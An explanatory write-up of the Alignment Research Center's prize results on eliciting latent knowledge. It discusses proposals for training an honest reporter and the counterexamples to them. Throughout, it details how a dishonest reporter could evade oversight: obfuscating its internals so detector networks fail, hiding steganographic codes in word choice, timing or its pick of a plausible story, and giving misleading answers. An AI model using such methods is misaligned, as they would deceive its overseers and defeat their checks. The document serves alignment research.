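The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave honorable mentions for two ideas that won no prize in any version. One was to reward a reporter when its answers vary with the predictor's internal state, and the other was to penalize a reporter if its internal workings help to predict what people believe. ARC also replied to seven other suggestions in a paragraph or two each, without saying whether any had earned money. Its account covers about 90% of the submissions and leaves out roughly 20.

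### Rewarding answers that vary

A human simulator gives the same answers whenever the footage is the same, while a direct translator's answers also change when there is a hidden theft. A designer might therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more, measuring the variation by how hard the answers are to predict or by how much they change when the predictor's state changes.

A dishonest reporter can score well on either measure by describing a randomly chosen situation as if it were the truth. It works out which situations a human would think possible after seeing the footage, and how likely each one is. It then picks one, using the predictor's state as a random seed (a source of arbitrary numbers).

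For example, suppose the camera shows the diamond in 100 cases. The diamond is really there in 90 of them, but in the other 10 a thief has taken it and put up a perfect screen. A human can't tell these cases apart but knows how often thieves succeed, so they estimate a 10% chance of theft. The random-seed reporter looks at the last digit of some number in the predictor's state that has nothing to do with the diamond. It answers "No, the diamond is gone" if the digit is 0, and "Yes, it is there" otherwise.

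If the designer measures variation by entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable an answer is, a reporter that answers "No" 10% of the time scores

$$-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.47\ \text{bits}.$$

| Reporter | "No" answers | Score | Correct answers | Thefts reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 0 | 0 bits | 90 | 0 of 10 |
| Direct translator | 10 | 0.47 bits | 100 | 10 of 10 |
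| Random-seed reporter | about 10 | 0.47 bits | about 82 | about 1 of 10 |

The random-seed reporter is right less often than the plain human simulator, yet it scores as well as the honest reporter. If the human put the chance of a theft at 30%, the random-seed reporter would score 0.88 bits, more than the honest reporter. Measuring sensitivity instead doesn't help, because changing a single digit of the predictor's state can flip the random-seed reporter's answer.

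The labeled training cases don't expose this reporter either. The human is sure of the answer in those cases, and when only one situation seems possible, every random draw picks it.

The reporter consists of a human simulator and a rule for reading a few digits, so if human simulation is much simpler and faster than direct translation, random-seed reporting is too. ARC considered this counterexample one it had already listed, and gave the best of these proposals only an honorable mention.

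### Penalizing a model of the human

Other entrants wanted to check whether the reporter contains a model of human thinking, as a simulator must. A designer could train a second network to predict human behavior from the reporter's activations, and penalize the reporter when those predictions are accurate. Or the designer could measure how much the reporter has to change before it predicts people accurately, or compare its structure with that of a network that already predicts them accurately.

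Training rewards every reporter, including the honest one, for matching human answers, so the penalty can't simply apply to predicting those answers. ARC suggested basing the penalty on something the training data leaves out, such as the answers people give when they are unsure, or their estimates of how unsure they are.

Calvin McCarter called this strategy "mind-blindness" in his entry, which received an honorable mention. He proposed deliberately training a human simulator, which predicts how people would explain their answers. A detector network then tries to reconstruct the simulator's activations from those of the reporter. The reporter earns reward for correct answers and loses reward when the detector succeeds.

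McCarter aimed the penalty at the reporter's internal values because a dishonest reporter could easily pretend to be bad at predicting explanations. He argued that it would be harder for the reporter to hide that it was simulating a human on real inputs. He hadn't fully checked the idea against the known counterexamples, and he asked for feedback.

ARC's counterexample was an obfuscated human simulator, which gives the same answers as a plain one but computes them in a form that other networks can't use. A crude version might compute how worried the human would be on a scale from 0 to 9, add a secret digit, and store only the last digit of the sum. If the worry is 7 and the secret digit is 5, it stores 2. A detector can't determine the human's worry from the 2 alone. But the secret digit must also appear somewhere in the activations, so a good detector could find it and undo the scrambling.

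Cryptographers study a much stronger version called indistinguishability obfuscation. *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for All Circuits* (Garg, Gentry and colleagues, 2013) describes it using two programs of the same size that give the same output for every input. The method is secure if someone who sees an obfuscated version of one program can't tell which of the two it came from.

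This obfuscation protects the human simulator if some other program of the same size gives the same answers without exposing a usable model of the human. The obfuscated simulator can't expose one either, because otherwise people could tell the two programs apart. ARC thought obfuscation this strong would stop other networks from adapting the reporter to essentially any other task, so they could only ask it questions and read the answers. ARC added that simpler obfuscation would be enough to defeat every entry it had received.

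The counterexample also depends on human simulation being much simpler and faster than direct translation. A simulator can then add obfuscation and still be the simpler and faster reporter. It matches the training answers and does badly at predicting people, as the penalty requires. Access to the simulator doesn't help a detector, because undoing the obfuscation may be harder than learning to predict people from scratch. A low penalty therefore doesn't show that the reporter is honest.

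One commenter, who had thought about the idea only a little, suggested applying the blinding to the predictor instead. The commenter argued that a predictor relying on an obfuscated human simulator would predict badly, so the designer could infer from good predictions that it wasn't using one. Even if this works, the reporter could still simulate a human on its own. The proposal also changes how the predictor is trained, which ARC wanted entrants to leave mostly alone.

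### Would obfuscation cost too much?

Another entrant objected that an obfuscated simulator would not keep using less computation than a direct translator, because obfuscation seems to need enormous amounts of it. The entrant quoted figures for three small programs. The figures for one of them, a 32-bit check, come from a 2017 test, and the others are estimates.

| Program | Time to obfuscate | Storage or memory | Time to run once |
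|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether 32 bits are all 1 | 23.5 minutes | 11.6 gigabytes | 77 milliseconds |
| AES, a standard encryption method | not given | 18 petabytes | about 272 years |
| Multiply two 2-bit numbers | $10^{27}$ years | 20 zettabytes | 130 million years |

Without obfuscation, the multiplication needs at most a few dozen logic gates. The entrant had found no better method and doubted that anyone could improve obfuscation enough to make an obfuscated simulator look like a simple translator.

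An organizer replied that if obfuscation is possible at all, it multiplies a program's size by a constant factor that depends only on the level of security. Let $s$ be the size of a plain human simulator, $k$ the obfuscation factor, and $t$ the size of a direct translator. The obfuscated simulator is smaller than the translator whenever $ks<t$. If $k$ is a trillion and the translator is $10^{15}$ times the size of the plain simulator, the obfuscated simulator is a thousandth the size of the translator. In the contest, the breaker could make the gap between $s$ and $t$ as large as necessary.

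The multiplication example doesn't fit this reply, because the computation that method needs grows exponentially with the size of the program. The breaker could still win by making the predictor even larger, since the human's model has a fixed size. But the resulting case would have little relevance to any computer that people could build.

Other cryptographers expected obfuscation to become more efficient. In the comments on Schneier on Security's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020), Chris Peikert pointed out that fully homomorphic encryption, which lets computers work on encrypted data, had improved by many orders of magnitude in a decade, and he expected something similar for obfuscation. Slashdot's *Computer Scientists Achieve 'Crown Jewel' of Cryptography* describes a construction that, according to a researcher named Ishai, removed any doubt that such obfuscation exists. The article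 describes the construction as far from ready for real-world use.

The entrant's figures may therefore overstate how long AES would eventually take. But even if it ran a billion times faster than in the estimate, each run would still take about nine seconds, while an ordinary computer needs less than a microsecond.

The organizer did not want the argument to rest entirely on cryptography. A trained network's weights are already hard to interpret, and training the network to be incomprehensible could make them much harder. In the organizer's view, the cryptographic result mattered mainly because it suggests that the side doing the hiding wins in the limit. Requiring the breaker to use the full power of indistinguishability obfuscation was, if anything, generous to the entrants.

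The entrant accepted that this was enough for a contest about worst cases, but still expected the side doing the reading to win in practice. People can't read a network's activations, but training shapes them so that later parts of the network can use them. If one network can learn to use a value, another should be able to learn to use it too, unless the first has found an elaborate cryptographic trick.

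The organizer partly agreed, saying that ARC's own work often assumed that gradient descent can't hide something from itself. But these proposals also need getting from an obfuscated simulator to a plain one to be simpler than getting from a direct translator to a human simulator. Otherwise, the penalty could fall just as heavily on the honest reporter.

Neither side had evidence from a trained reporter. The overhead figures are for programs obfuscated well enough to withstand any realistic attempt to read them, but a reporter only has to defeat one particular detector, which may be much easier. However, nobody showed that ordinary training would find even a simple obfuscation that works against a detector that keeps learning.

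### Reporters that fit many predictors

The same counterexample defeats a related idea that Christiano and colleagues had considered, which was to penalize reporters that give consistent answers with many different predictors. A human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it should work with any predictor that supplies them. A direct translator depends on where a particular predictor stores its knowledge, so it should give nonsense when connected to another.

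A human simulator can avoid the penalty by running a few tests to check which predictor it has. It simulates a human if the predictor behaves as expected and gives inconsistent answers if it doesn't. This makes the simulator appear to depend on one predictor, even though the check doesn't help it answer questions.

Two entrants tried to fix the penalty by extending it to reporters that are easy to change into ones that work with many predictors. This would penalize a simulator with a separate check, because removing the check turns it into a general-purpose simulator.

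If the check is obfuscated along with the rest of the program, nobody can find and remove it. Adapting the reporter to a second predictor is then as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch. A direct translator might also be hard to adapt, in which case the two reporters receive similar penalties. ARC again assumed that an obfuscated simulator would still be simpler than a translator, so the same dispute about complexity applies here.

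### Better labels

Many of the remaining proposals were attempts to train the reporter on more accurate answers. One version uses a series of increasingly careful judges. Let $H(n)$ be the judgments of the $n$th judge, and suppose they eventually become correct as $n$ increases. The designer trains the reporter on $H(1)$ up to $H(N)$ and hopes it learns to answer truthfully.

However, the reporter may learn to imitate a better judge than any in the training data instead of translating the predictor's knowledge. Suppose the judges have between 1 and 100 hours to investigate the vault, and the reporter learns to answer like someone with 1,000 hours. If simulating that person is easier than translating the predictor's knowledge, training does not favor a reporter that translates. The reporter then misses any tampering that takes more than 1,000 hours to discover.

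A designer can prevent this by labeling each judgment with the judge's number of hours, $n$, and requiring the reporter to reproduce every judge's mistakes. A reporter that always imitates the person with 1,000 hours then does badly, because the person with 1 hour makes different mistakes. The designer hopes the reporter will learn the general relationship between $n$ and the judgments, and can then answer for an enormous $n$.

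ARC thought the simplest way for the reporter to succeed in training was to model the process that produced the data, including how it produces each value of $n$. If the designer then asks for a judge with a billion hours, the reporter may treat the number as a typo, because no real judge had that long. It would then predict the answers that usually accompany typos, and those answers might not be true.

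AI assistants could also improve the labels, either by helping people investigate or by arguing about whether the reporter's answers are misleading. ARC had already allowed for this, because by "human simulator" it meant a simulation of the result of a long process in which people use each AI to help train the next. Giving people better assistants therefore also gives the simulator a better-informed person to imitate.

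This stronger simulator might be too slow or complicated for training to select, or it might answer every question correctly. But an entrant would have to explain why either would be true, and how the training questions make the simulator's complexity matter.

One commenter raised a further difficulty with debate. In ARC's hard cases, the predictor's model works well for no reason that a person can follow. To convince a judge that the diamond is in the room, a debater must argue that this enormous model describes the world accurately and that it implies the diamond is there. A person may be unable to check either step. Another commenter thought the missing information was simpler, because a person would change their mind as soon as they learned it. Both comments have a point, since a person can easily understand a sentence such as "the camera has been hacked" even when the evidence for it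 is hard to understand.

Using simulated vaults would remove the need for human judges. In a simulation the designer knows where the diamond is, so every label can be correct, even for a perfect theft. The designer would train a reporter on a wide range of simulations and hope it stays truthful in the real world.

The obstacle is that it is hard to build simulations that are realistic and varied enough. A predictor that learns only from inferior simulations may predict the real world worse than a competitor trained on real data. If the designer trains on both simulated and real data, the reporter might translate honestly inside the simulations and do something else outside them. ARC saw no clear reason why progress in machine learning would solve this. A network could learn to simulate the world more realistically, but the designer would then have to find out what that network knows about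 the simulated diamond, which is the original problem.

Some entrants proposed adding, randomizing or hardening sensors, and ARC referred them to its earlier post on counterexamples.

### Making the simulator's task harder

Other entrants kept the human labels but tried to make human simulation harder. For example, a designer could randomly remove parts of the input. If a removed frame might have shown the thief, a simulator must infer whether the human saw the thief before it can predict the human's answer. A translator, in principle, needs only information about what happened.

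ARC replied that a modified simulator could make its best guess from the remaining data. It can also ignore possibilities that would have left the human unsure, because the designer keeps only cases in which the human was confident of the answer. Working with missing data takes extra work, but any predictor that has to use the incomplete input would need to do it, so it doesn't count specifically against simulation.

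Rewarding the reporter for being useful to a person also favors the wrong reporter. Suppose the reward depends on how well a person can predict the next few minutes of footage after hearing the reporter's answers. If a screen showing a perfect image of the diamond hides an empty pedestal, a human simulator says that the diamond is there, and the listener correctly expects to see it in the footage. An honest reporter says that the diamond is gone, so a listener who isn't told about the screen wrongly expects to see an empty pedestal.

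More generally, the simulator describes a world that works as people expect, so people can predict it well with their usual reasoning. The simulator must forecast the later footage before it can choose its answers, so it needs more computation. But if an entrant tries to penalize this extra computation, the breaker can return to the listed case in which the predictor detects successful tampering before it computes what is actually true.

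Training many reporters and keeping those that agree has a simpler flaw. Different training data or random starting points might produce different reporters, but agreement doesn't show which of them are honest. If 97 out of 100 are human simulators and three are direct translators, the simulators agree that the diamond is safe, and the designer discards the only three that could have exposed the theft. If training favors one kind of human simulator, that kind benefits most from a vote. ARC thought that getting even one direct translator into the group would be most of the achievement.

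### Choosing the honest reporter after training

After the results came out, one entrant asked whether anyone else had proposed identifying the honest reporter after training. The entrant's own plan was to give many trained reporters random inputs far more complicated than the training cases, to which translators and simulators should respond differently. ARC's report suggested that training produces translators less often, so the smaller group of reporters, or the outliers, would be more likely to be honest.

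Another commenter replied that there would be far more than two groups, because a human simulator can behave differently outside the training cases in exponentially many ways. If it has 40 independent quirks that training doesn't correct, each of which may be present or absent, there are $2^{40}$ versions, or about a trillion. The commenter thought each version was more likely to arise than all the direct translators combined, so an unusual reporter would most likely be an unusual simulator. The entrant agreed that evidence from a single feature would be tiny and called the idea an interesting dead end.

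An organizer said that ARC would more or less declare victory if a person could look at two reporters and tell which was the direct translator, but it is hard to explain how the person would know.

Another commenter pointed out that a designer who had a precise way to tell honest reporters from simulators could also use it as a regularizer during training. This would usually be more efficient, because training that strongly favors simulators might never produce an honest reporter to select. One argument for testing only after training is that a test used during training may reward the reporter for passing without being honest. That advantage shrinks if the designer keeps training new reporters until one passes, because a dishonest reporter could still be the one that passes.

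## Can usefulness to another AI make a reporter honest?

The most popular winning idea was to reward a reporter when its answers help a second AI do a task. It builds on a proposal to reward varied answers, which fails because a reporter can earn that reward by answering at random. Random answers should help the second AI much less than true ones, so entrants hoped that rewarding usefulness would favor honesty.

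### How the reward works

In most of these entries, according to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the second AI had to guess the predictor's latent state. Training repeats four steps:

1. The predictor processes a case and arrives at a latent state $z$.
2. The reporter reads $z$ and answers a list of questions $q$.
3. The second AI sees the questions and answers, but not $z$, and guesses what $z$ is.
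4. Training adjusts the second AI to guess better, and adjusts the reporter so that its answers allow better guesses.

In symbols, training looks for the reporter $R$ with the lowest value of

$$L_{\text{labels}}(R)+\lambda\,\min_{B\in\mathcal{B}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[d\big(z,\;B(q,R(z,q))\big)\Big].$$

$B$ is the second AI, and $\mathcal{B}$ contains every AI that fits within a fixed computing budget. $d$ measures how far the guess is from the real state, $\mathbb{E}$ averages this distance over many cases, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that average. $L_{\text{labels}}$ is the usual penalty for contradicting human answers in easy cases. The new term needs no human answers, so the designer can also apply it to thefts that nobody can detect.

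Some entrants gave the second AI only a few answers, while others let it question the reporter freely until it had a complete picture of the vault in human terms. The second AI's task was sometimes to predict future footage and sometimes to act in the physical world, such as by defending the sensors or tampering with them. ARC grouped these entries together because they faced the same difficulty.

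A human simulator should do badly at this task, because its answers don't let the second AI tell a safe vault from a perfectly hidden theft. A direct translator reports the thief, the screen and the missing diamond, and each of these facts helps the second AI narrow down the predictor's state.

Limiting the second AI's computing power is meant to make random answers less useful to it. The random-seed reporter's answers depend on the predictor's state, so an AI with unlimited computing power could learn something from them. But suppose the state consists of 40 bits, and the reporter scrambles them thoroughly before picking a plausible situation to describe. The second AI might have to try all $2^{40}$ states, about 1.1 trillion, to find which ones would produce the answers it received. It can use honest answers without such a search, which is why ARC found the proposal most plausible when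 the second AI has limited computing power.

### Hidden messages in ordinary answers

However, the reporter can help the second AI without scrambling anything, by sending it pieces of the predictor's state in a simple code. This is steganography, which means hiding information in messages that look ordinary.

The reporter can hide a code in its wording. If it has 16 ways to say that the diamond is on the pedestal, its choice among them carries $\log_2 16=4$ bits, and 100 such answers carry 400 bits. The second AI can learn the code because it trains alongside the reporter. A person reading the answers would notice only small changes of style.

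The reporter can also pass information through its answers to questions that people can't settle, since people have no labels to check those made-up answers against. Suppose there are 20 such yes-or-no questions. The reporter could answer "yes" to question 7 whenever the seventh number in the predictor's state is positive, and treat the other 19 questions the same way. If each number is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the answers carry 20 bits about the state.

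True answers usually carry less. If the true answer to each question is "yes" 95% of the time, and the answers are independent, an honest reporter conveys

$$20\,\big(-0.95\log_2 0.95-0.05\log_2 0.05\big)\approx 5.7\ \text{bits}.$$

The code carries 20 bits, about three and a half times the 5.7 bits that the honest reporter conveys when the true answers are independent. If the answers depend on each other, the honest reporter conveys less. It can match the code only if the true answers are as unpredictable as fair coin tosses.

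These figures measure information, which isn't quite the same as usefulness. An honest answer may give the second AI the result of a calculation it couldn't do itself, just as the prime factors of a huge number would help someone with only a pocket calculator. But a dishonest reporter can do the same calculation and send the result in code, so it can help in the same way.

### Closing the easy channels

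Entrants tried to block simple codes in two main ways. The first was to remove the reporter's freedom to choose words, either by reducing each answer to its meaning or by asking only questions with a few possible answers. A reporter that can answer only "yes" or "no" can't hide 4 bits in its phrasing.

The other was to require answers to be consistent with each other, so that the reporter can't make up each one separately. For example, the reporter might be asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal, whether it is in the thief's pack, and whether the pack is empty. Without the requirement, there are eight possible combinations of answers, or 3 bits. But the diamond can't be in two places, and a pack that contains it isn't empty, so only five combinations are consistent, or about 2.3 bits.

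The loss of capacity is small here, but sending a hidden message also becomes harder. With thousands of connected questions, the reporter must find a set of answers that both encodes the message and describes a possible world, and the second AI must recover the message from those answers. ARC thought consistency checks could greatly increase the computation needed for steganography, perhaps enough that helping through honest answers would take less computation.

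A commenter on the contest, throwaway8238, doubted that narrowing the channel would be enough, because even a single yes-or-no answer can leak information through its timing. If the second AI can distinguish 1,024 different delays, the delay carries 10 bits. A designer can block this channel by delivering every answer at a fixed time, but the meaning of the answers can still carry a message.

### Choosing a story that carries a message

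In the harder counterexample, the reporter encodes its message in its choice of a complete story about the vault. It picks a story that a person would find plausible after seeing the footage, then answers every question as if that story were true, so its answers agree with each other.

Suppose the footage is compatible with 1,024 equally plausible stories, numbered from 0 to 1,023. The reporter can send the number 613 by describing story 613. This conveys 10 bits without odd phrasing or contradictions. Like the random-seed reporter, this one passes the labeled training cases.

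Numbering the stories may be impractical, because a story about a whole building involves too many connected facts for the reporter to list every combination. ARC acknowledged that there may be no efficient way to encode a message like this in general. The breaker therefore has to assume that the reporter can vary some facts about the world with little computation.

In the simplest example, a reporter can send 20 bits by inventing 20 separate facts about the dark side of the moon. These facts have no bearing on the vault, so they don't contradict anything else. A designer can prevent this by asking only about matters relevant to the vault.

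Tampering gives the reporter similar freedom inside the vault. If a screen may be covering the camera, the footage reveals very little about what is behind it. The thief might have used any of four entrances, eight tools and 16 hiding places for the diamond. That makes 512 possible stories, enough to encode 9 bits, and a question about any of these details is clearly relevant. The footage also leaves open whether there was any tampering, so the reporter has an incentive to use that answer for its message too. It might then answer that the diamond is safe only because "safe" is the symbol its code calls for.

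Because the breaker has to assume that such freedom exists, ARC gave prizes to the proposals that blocked simple codes and only honorable mentions to the others. ARC's examples show where the freedom might come from, but not that a reporter and a second AI would find such a code during training, or that using it would be easier than honest translation in a realistic system.

### A predictor that has to ask questions

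Victoria Krakovna, Varma and Kumar entered a prize-winning version, with advice from Rohin Shah. They proposed making part of the predictor depend on the reporter, rather than adding a separate AI. The first part of the system watches the opening half of a video and builds a model of what is happening. The second part has to predict the rest of the video, but can learn about that model only by asking questions in ordinary language.

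The reasoning was that a human simulator would pass on less of the system's knowledge than a direct translator. If predicting a video well takes more understanding than people have, the other AI needs answers that draw on the system's own understanding. A simulator's answers don't, so the predictions would be worse and training would favor the translator. This works only if the training data includes videos that take more than human understanding to predict well.

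Three kinds of training would run at the same time. The whole system learns to predict the second half of the video from recorded examples. The part that asks questions learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, because it has to choose each question before the answer's usefulness can be measured. The reporter is also trained on questions that people have answered, to keep its language close to ordinary human language. After training, the designer could use the reporter to check possible plans for the vault.

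Krakovna, Varma and Kumar described two ways the reporter could cheat. It might hide information in its answers, or the second part might just ask what the input was, in which case a human simulator could describe the footage and the second part could do all the reasoning itself. They suggested penalizing answers that are long or have high entropy, and training another network to recognize questions and answers that don't sound human so that those could be penalized too.

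One reader could see no simple solution to steganography and asked how these penalties would stop it. The reply was that an entropy penalty would discourage simple codes, provided that coded answers are less predictable than true ones. That holds for the 20 questions above, where the penalty would count 20 bits for the coded answers and 5.7 for the honest ones.

The reply also conceded that an entropy penalty doesn't stop a reporter from encoding a message in its choice of plausible world. If people think each of the 20 questions has a 95% chance of being answered "yes", a reporter can pick plausible stories in which "yes" is the answer 95% of the time. Its answers then have the same 5.7 bits of entropy as the honest reporter's, so it gets the same penalty while sending a message of its choice.

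Forcing all knowledge through questions and answers could also make the predictor worse, especially if the designer penalizes long answers. Krakovna and her coauthors hoped that it would be only slightly worse if a short summary, such as whether the diamond is in the room, was enough for good predictions. This is unlikely in ARC's hardest cases, where the best predictions depend on concepts that people don't have. ARC awarded the prize even though it had told entrants to leave the predictor's training mostly unchanged.

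### Using several reporters

Another entrant, commenting under the Alignment Research Center's results, had independently proposed placing the reporter between two parts of the vault's AI, one that plans and one that acts. The acting part would receive its instructions only through a randomly chosen chain of reporters, as in a game of telephone. The designer would discard any reporter that stopped using human concepts.

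The entrant hoped that using several reporters would make a hidden code harder to settle on, but suspected that the reporters could still use human words in unintended ways. The filter has the same weakness, since "the diamond is safe" uses only human concepts whether it is true, false or part of a code.

Another commenter hoped to use the fact that separately trained AIs would probably invent different codes. If the AIs have only the true content in common, a designer might be able to remove everything else. The commenter suggested giving one AI's notes on its internal state to another AI, but expected them to develop a shared code eventually, though with more difficulty. That seems right, because training rewards the reading AI for understanding whatever code the writing AI uses. Keeping the AIs apart would avoid this, but the designer would then need another way to compare their answers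 and identify what they share. Human simulators could also agree with each other without any code.

One entrant in the same discussion, who had won $10,000 for a proposal of this kind, recommended it to readers interested in the approach but didn't find the method very promising in practice.

### Running the reporter in reverse

Another proposal kept the task of guessing the predictor's state but had the guesser learn from human answers. The guesser is a generator that produces a state to fit a given question and answer, whereas an ordinary reporter produces an answer from a state and a question. The generator learns from the easy cases, for which the designer has the question, the correct human answer and the predictor's state.

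The entrant was probably P, the anonymous winner of $10,000 in the first round. Another commenter in the thread attributed a "Bayesian updating idea" to P. ARC listed P under a different family, however, so the prize may have been for another proposal.

To answer a new question, the system compares how well the actual state fits each possible answer. Let $z$ be the state, $Q$ the question and $A$ an answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives

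$$P(A\mid Q,z)=\frac{P(z\mid Q,A)\,P(A\mid Q)}{\sum_{A'}P(z\mid Q,A')\,P(A'\mid Q)}.$$

The generator supplies $P(z\mid Q,A)$, the probability of the state given an answer. $P(A\mid Q)$ is the answer's prior probability, before the state is taken into account, and the sum covers all possible answers $A'$. Suppose that "Yes, the diamond is there" has a prior probability of 90%, but the generator assigns the state a probability 1,000 times higher given "No". The formula then gives "No" a probability of about 99%. The entrant expected the right answer to fit the state so much better that the prior would hardly matter, just as a decent image generator almost never draws a cat when asked for a dog.

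The entrant claimed that steganography couldn't help this system. In the other proposals, the reporter writes the answers that the second AI reads, so the two can develop a shared code. In this system, people write the answers that the generator learns from, and the generator can't change them.

The generator could still learn either what the answers mean or what people believe when they give them. The entrant argued that the honest version is simpler because, given "diamond", it just produces a state that contains a diamond. The dishonest version first has to work out which situations would lead a person to say "diamond", including a real diamond and a screen with a picture of one. The human answers in the training cases are always correct, so this extra work brings no benefit there.

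One commenter objected that a generator could be dishonest without imitating people exactly. Several parts of the predictor's state may correlate with the word "diamond", and training might connect the word to the wrong one. The entrant replied that this is a problem for ordinary reporters, which can rely on either of two signals that always occur together, but that a generator has to produce the whole state, including both the diamond and the picture of it.

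The entrant expected the generator to produce the world first and then produce the footage from that world. If the generator instead used the answer to produce the world and the footage separately, the system would care about both the real diamond and the one on the screen. The entrant considered this "not a terrible failure mode".

Suppose the real diamond's presence is evidence favoring "Yes" over "No" by 1,000 to one, as is a diamond in the footage, and the absence of either favors "No" by the same ratio. In a safe vault, the combined evidence favors "Yes" by a million to one. After a theft behind a perfect screen, the two pieces of evidence cancel out, leaving the system with its prior of 90% for "Yes". A search for the plan with the highest probability of "Yes" would therefore prefer the safe vault, but a person who asked after the theft whether the diamond was still there would probably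 get the wrong answer.

To strengthen the link to reality, the entrant suggested using training cases in which a trusted operator sets up situations that are hard for others to judge and supplies the correct answers. The footage in these cases is a poor guide to the answer, so a generator that produces the footage from the answer, and then the world from the footage, loses information it needs. A generator that produces the world first keeps that information.

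Another worry was that the real world would contain states unlike any in training. For example, the designer might have forgotten to include a case where turning off the lights disables some sensors but not others. The generator could then assign the state a tiny probability whatever the answer, and a system that rejected all such states would be safe but of little use. Bayes' rule can still compare two tiny probabilities, but for a very unfamiliar state the difference between them may depend more on the generator's errors than on the diamond.

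### An unresolved counterexample

The organizer who discussed the entry, whom the entrant called Paul (evidently Paul Christiano), at first assumed a different version, in which the generator would produce the state one value at a time, using the earlier values to predict the next. He thought that by far the most important thing for such a generator to learn would be a copy of the predictor, which already specifies how each value follows from the others.

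The entrant called this probably the worst possible generator, because it imposes an order on the values, which undermines the argument that the world comes first. The proposal specified a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that generates a complete example from random numbers and a given condition, here the question and answer. It also penalized large weights in the part that produces the state, using weight size as a rough measure of complexity.

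Christiano then realized that he had been reading the entrant's second submission throughout the discussion and hadn't noticed that the fifth was very similar. He agreed that the version with the autoencoder was the most promising and, at least for the moment, found it more promising than the proposals that steganography could defeat.

Christiano still had the practical concern that a single answer reveals very little about the state. A yes-or-no answer can save an ideal generator at most one bit on average, while describing the whole state may take millions. Training might therefore produce a generator that ignores the answer, since such a generator would be simpler and almost as accurate. He set this concern aside by assuming that the designer could choose settings that made the answer worth using.

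His main objection resembled the counterexample to penalizing reporters that read late stages of the predictor's computation. The generator might learn that every training case comes with a correct human answer, and so assign a very low probability to hidden tampering. But if it fills in evidence of tampering before it fills in what happened to the diamond, it has reason to stop treating the human's answer as correct, and a "Yes" no longer leads it to predict that the diamond is there.

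This could lead to a wrong answer. In an example with made-up numbers, a thief has put up a perfect screen and taken the diamond, and both answers are equally likely beforehand.

| Part of the state | Generator still trusts the human answer | Generator has noticed the tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The footage shows a diamond | Favors "Yes" by 1,000 to 1 | Favors "Yes" by 1,000 to 1 |
| The pedestal is empty | Favors "No" by 1,000,000 to 1 | Favors neither |
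| Combined evidence | Favors "No" by 1,000 to 1 | Favors "Yes" by 1,000 to 1 |

In both columns, the generator has the information that the pedestal is empty. In the second column, it no longer counts this as evidence against "Yes", because it has inferred that a person could be wrong. The answer then depends on the footage.

Christiano thought a counterexample of this kind would probably work, but he hadn't described it formally. He found the proposal "somewhat harder to counterexample" than the one about late stages of the computation, and said he would think about it a bit more.

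The entrant replied that nothing in training would lead the generator to behave like this. People are always right in the training cases, so a rule that allows for human error makes the generator neither smaller nor more accurate. The entrant asked for pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, to check whether removing the extra steps would give a better generator. This objection is reasonable if the generator has a separate rule for human error, but weaker if the generator allows for such error through the general reasoning it already uses to produce realistic states.

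The entrant later said they no longer endorsed that reply. The discussion appears to have ended there, without a formal counterexample from Christiano or a revised defense from the entrant.

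## Can limits on the reporter's inputs or outputs make it honest?

A reporter rewarded for being useful can still choose answers that carry a code. Three other winning families of proposals restricted the reporter more directly. Sam Marks, who won the contest's largest award, wanted the reporter's answers to change smoothly as the world changes. Six entries limited how much of the predictor's internal state the reporter could use. Two more, one from Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer and one from the anonymous entrant P, would give it only a compressed version of that state.

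### Answers that change smoothly

Suppose a thief tries to steal the diamond many times, each time raising a screen in front of the camera. The screen plays a film of the room with the diamond in place. It takes 1 second to go up in the first attempt, half a second in the second, a quarter in the third, and so on. A person watching the footage can notice the screen only if a frame shows it partway up. In the Alignment Research Center's version, the tenth screen is the first to go up entirely between two frames.

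By then the screen takes 1/512 of a second, so the story works only if the camera records between 256 and 512 frames per second. In the table, the camera records 400 frames per second, so the frames are 2.5 milliseconds apart. The last two columns show each reporter's answer to "Is the diamond in the room?"

| Attempt | Time for the screen to go up | Frames that catch it | Direct translator | Human simulator |
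|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | about 400 | No | No |
| 2 | 500 milliseconds | about 200 | No | No |
| 3 | 250 milliseconds | about 100 | No | No |
| 9 | 3.9 milliseconds | 1 or 2 | No | No |
| 10 | 2.0 milliseconds | none, if the thief times it well | No | Yes |

The theft is almost the same in the ninth and tenth attempts, and the two videos differ by a frame or two, but the human simulator reverses its answer.

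ARC explained the jump by noting that a human simulator works backward, from the footage to the world. A process can be smooth in one direction and abrupt in the other. For example, a clock's hour hand moves smoothly from noon to midnight. But if someone knows only that the time is within those twelve hours and reads it from the hand, their answer will jump from 11:59 p.m. back to noon when the hand reaches the top.

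A designer could therefore penalize the reporter for large changes of answer when the world has changed only a little. In one version, the designer picks pairs of cases in which the predictor's latent states, $z$ and $z'$, are close together, asks the same question $q$ about both, and trains the reporter $R$ to minimize

$$L_{\text{labels}}(R)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\lVert z-z'\rVert<\delta}\Big[D\big(R(z,q),\,R(z',q)\big)\Big].$$

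$D$ measures how far apart the two answers are, $\delta$ sets how close the states must be, and $\lambda$ weights the penalty. $L_{\text{labels}}$ is again the penalty for contradicting human answers in easy cases.

This penalty works badly for yes-or-no questions, because the true answer can also change abruptly. For example, a tiny nudge may determine whether a diamond balanced on the edge of the pedestal stays or falls. ARC suggested asking about things that people expect to vary smoothly, such as the positions and orientations of objects.

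Suppose the thief always ends up 10 meters from the pedestal. The translator reports that distance in both the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator reports 10 meters and then 0. If $D$ is the squared difference, the simulator's penalty for this pair is 100 and the translator's is 0. The simulator could reduce its penalty by changing its answer gradually over 100 borderline attempts, in which people would be too unsure to supply a label. Each step would be 0.1 meters, and the penalties would add up to 1, which is still more than the translator's 0.

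### When a small change means a lot

This penalty works only if similar worlds have similar latent states. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that describes the world in sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the text but can reverse its meaning.

For example, suppose the predictor's description is 1,000 words long and includes the sentences "A screen hides the pedestal" and "The diamond is on the pedestal". Adding "not" to the second sentence changes about 0.1% of the text. The direct translator's answer correctly flips from "Yes" to "No", but it incurs a penalty for the change. The human simulator uses only the sentences about the footage, which are the same in both descriptions, so it answers "Yes" both times and avoids the penalty, which now favors the wrong reporter.

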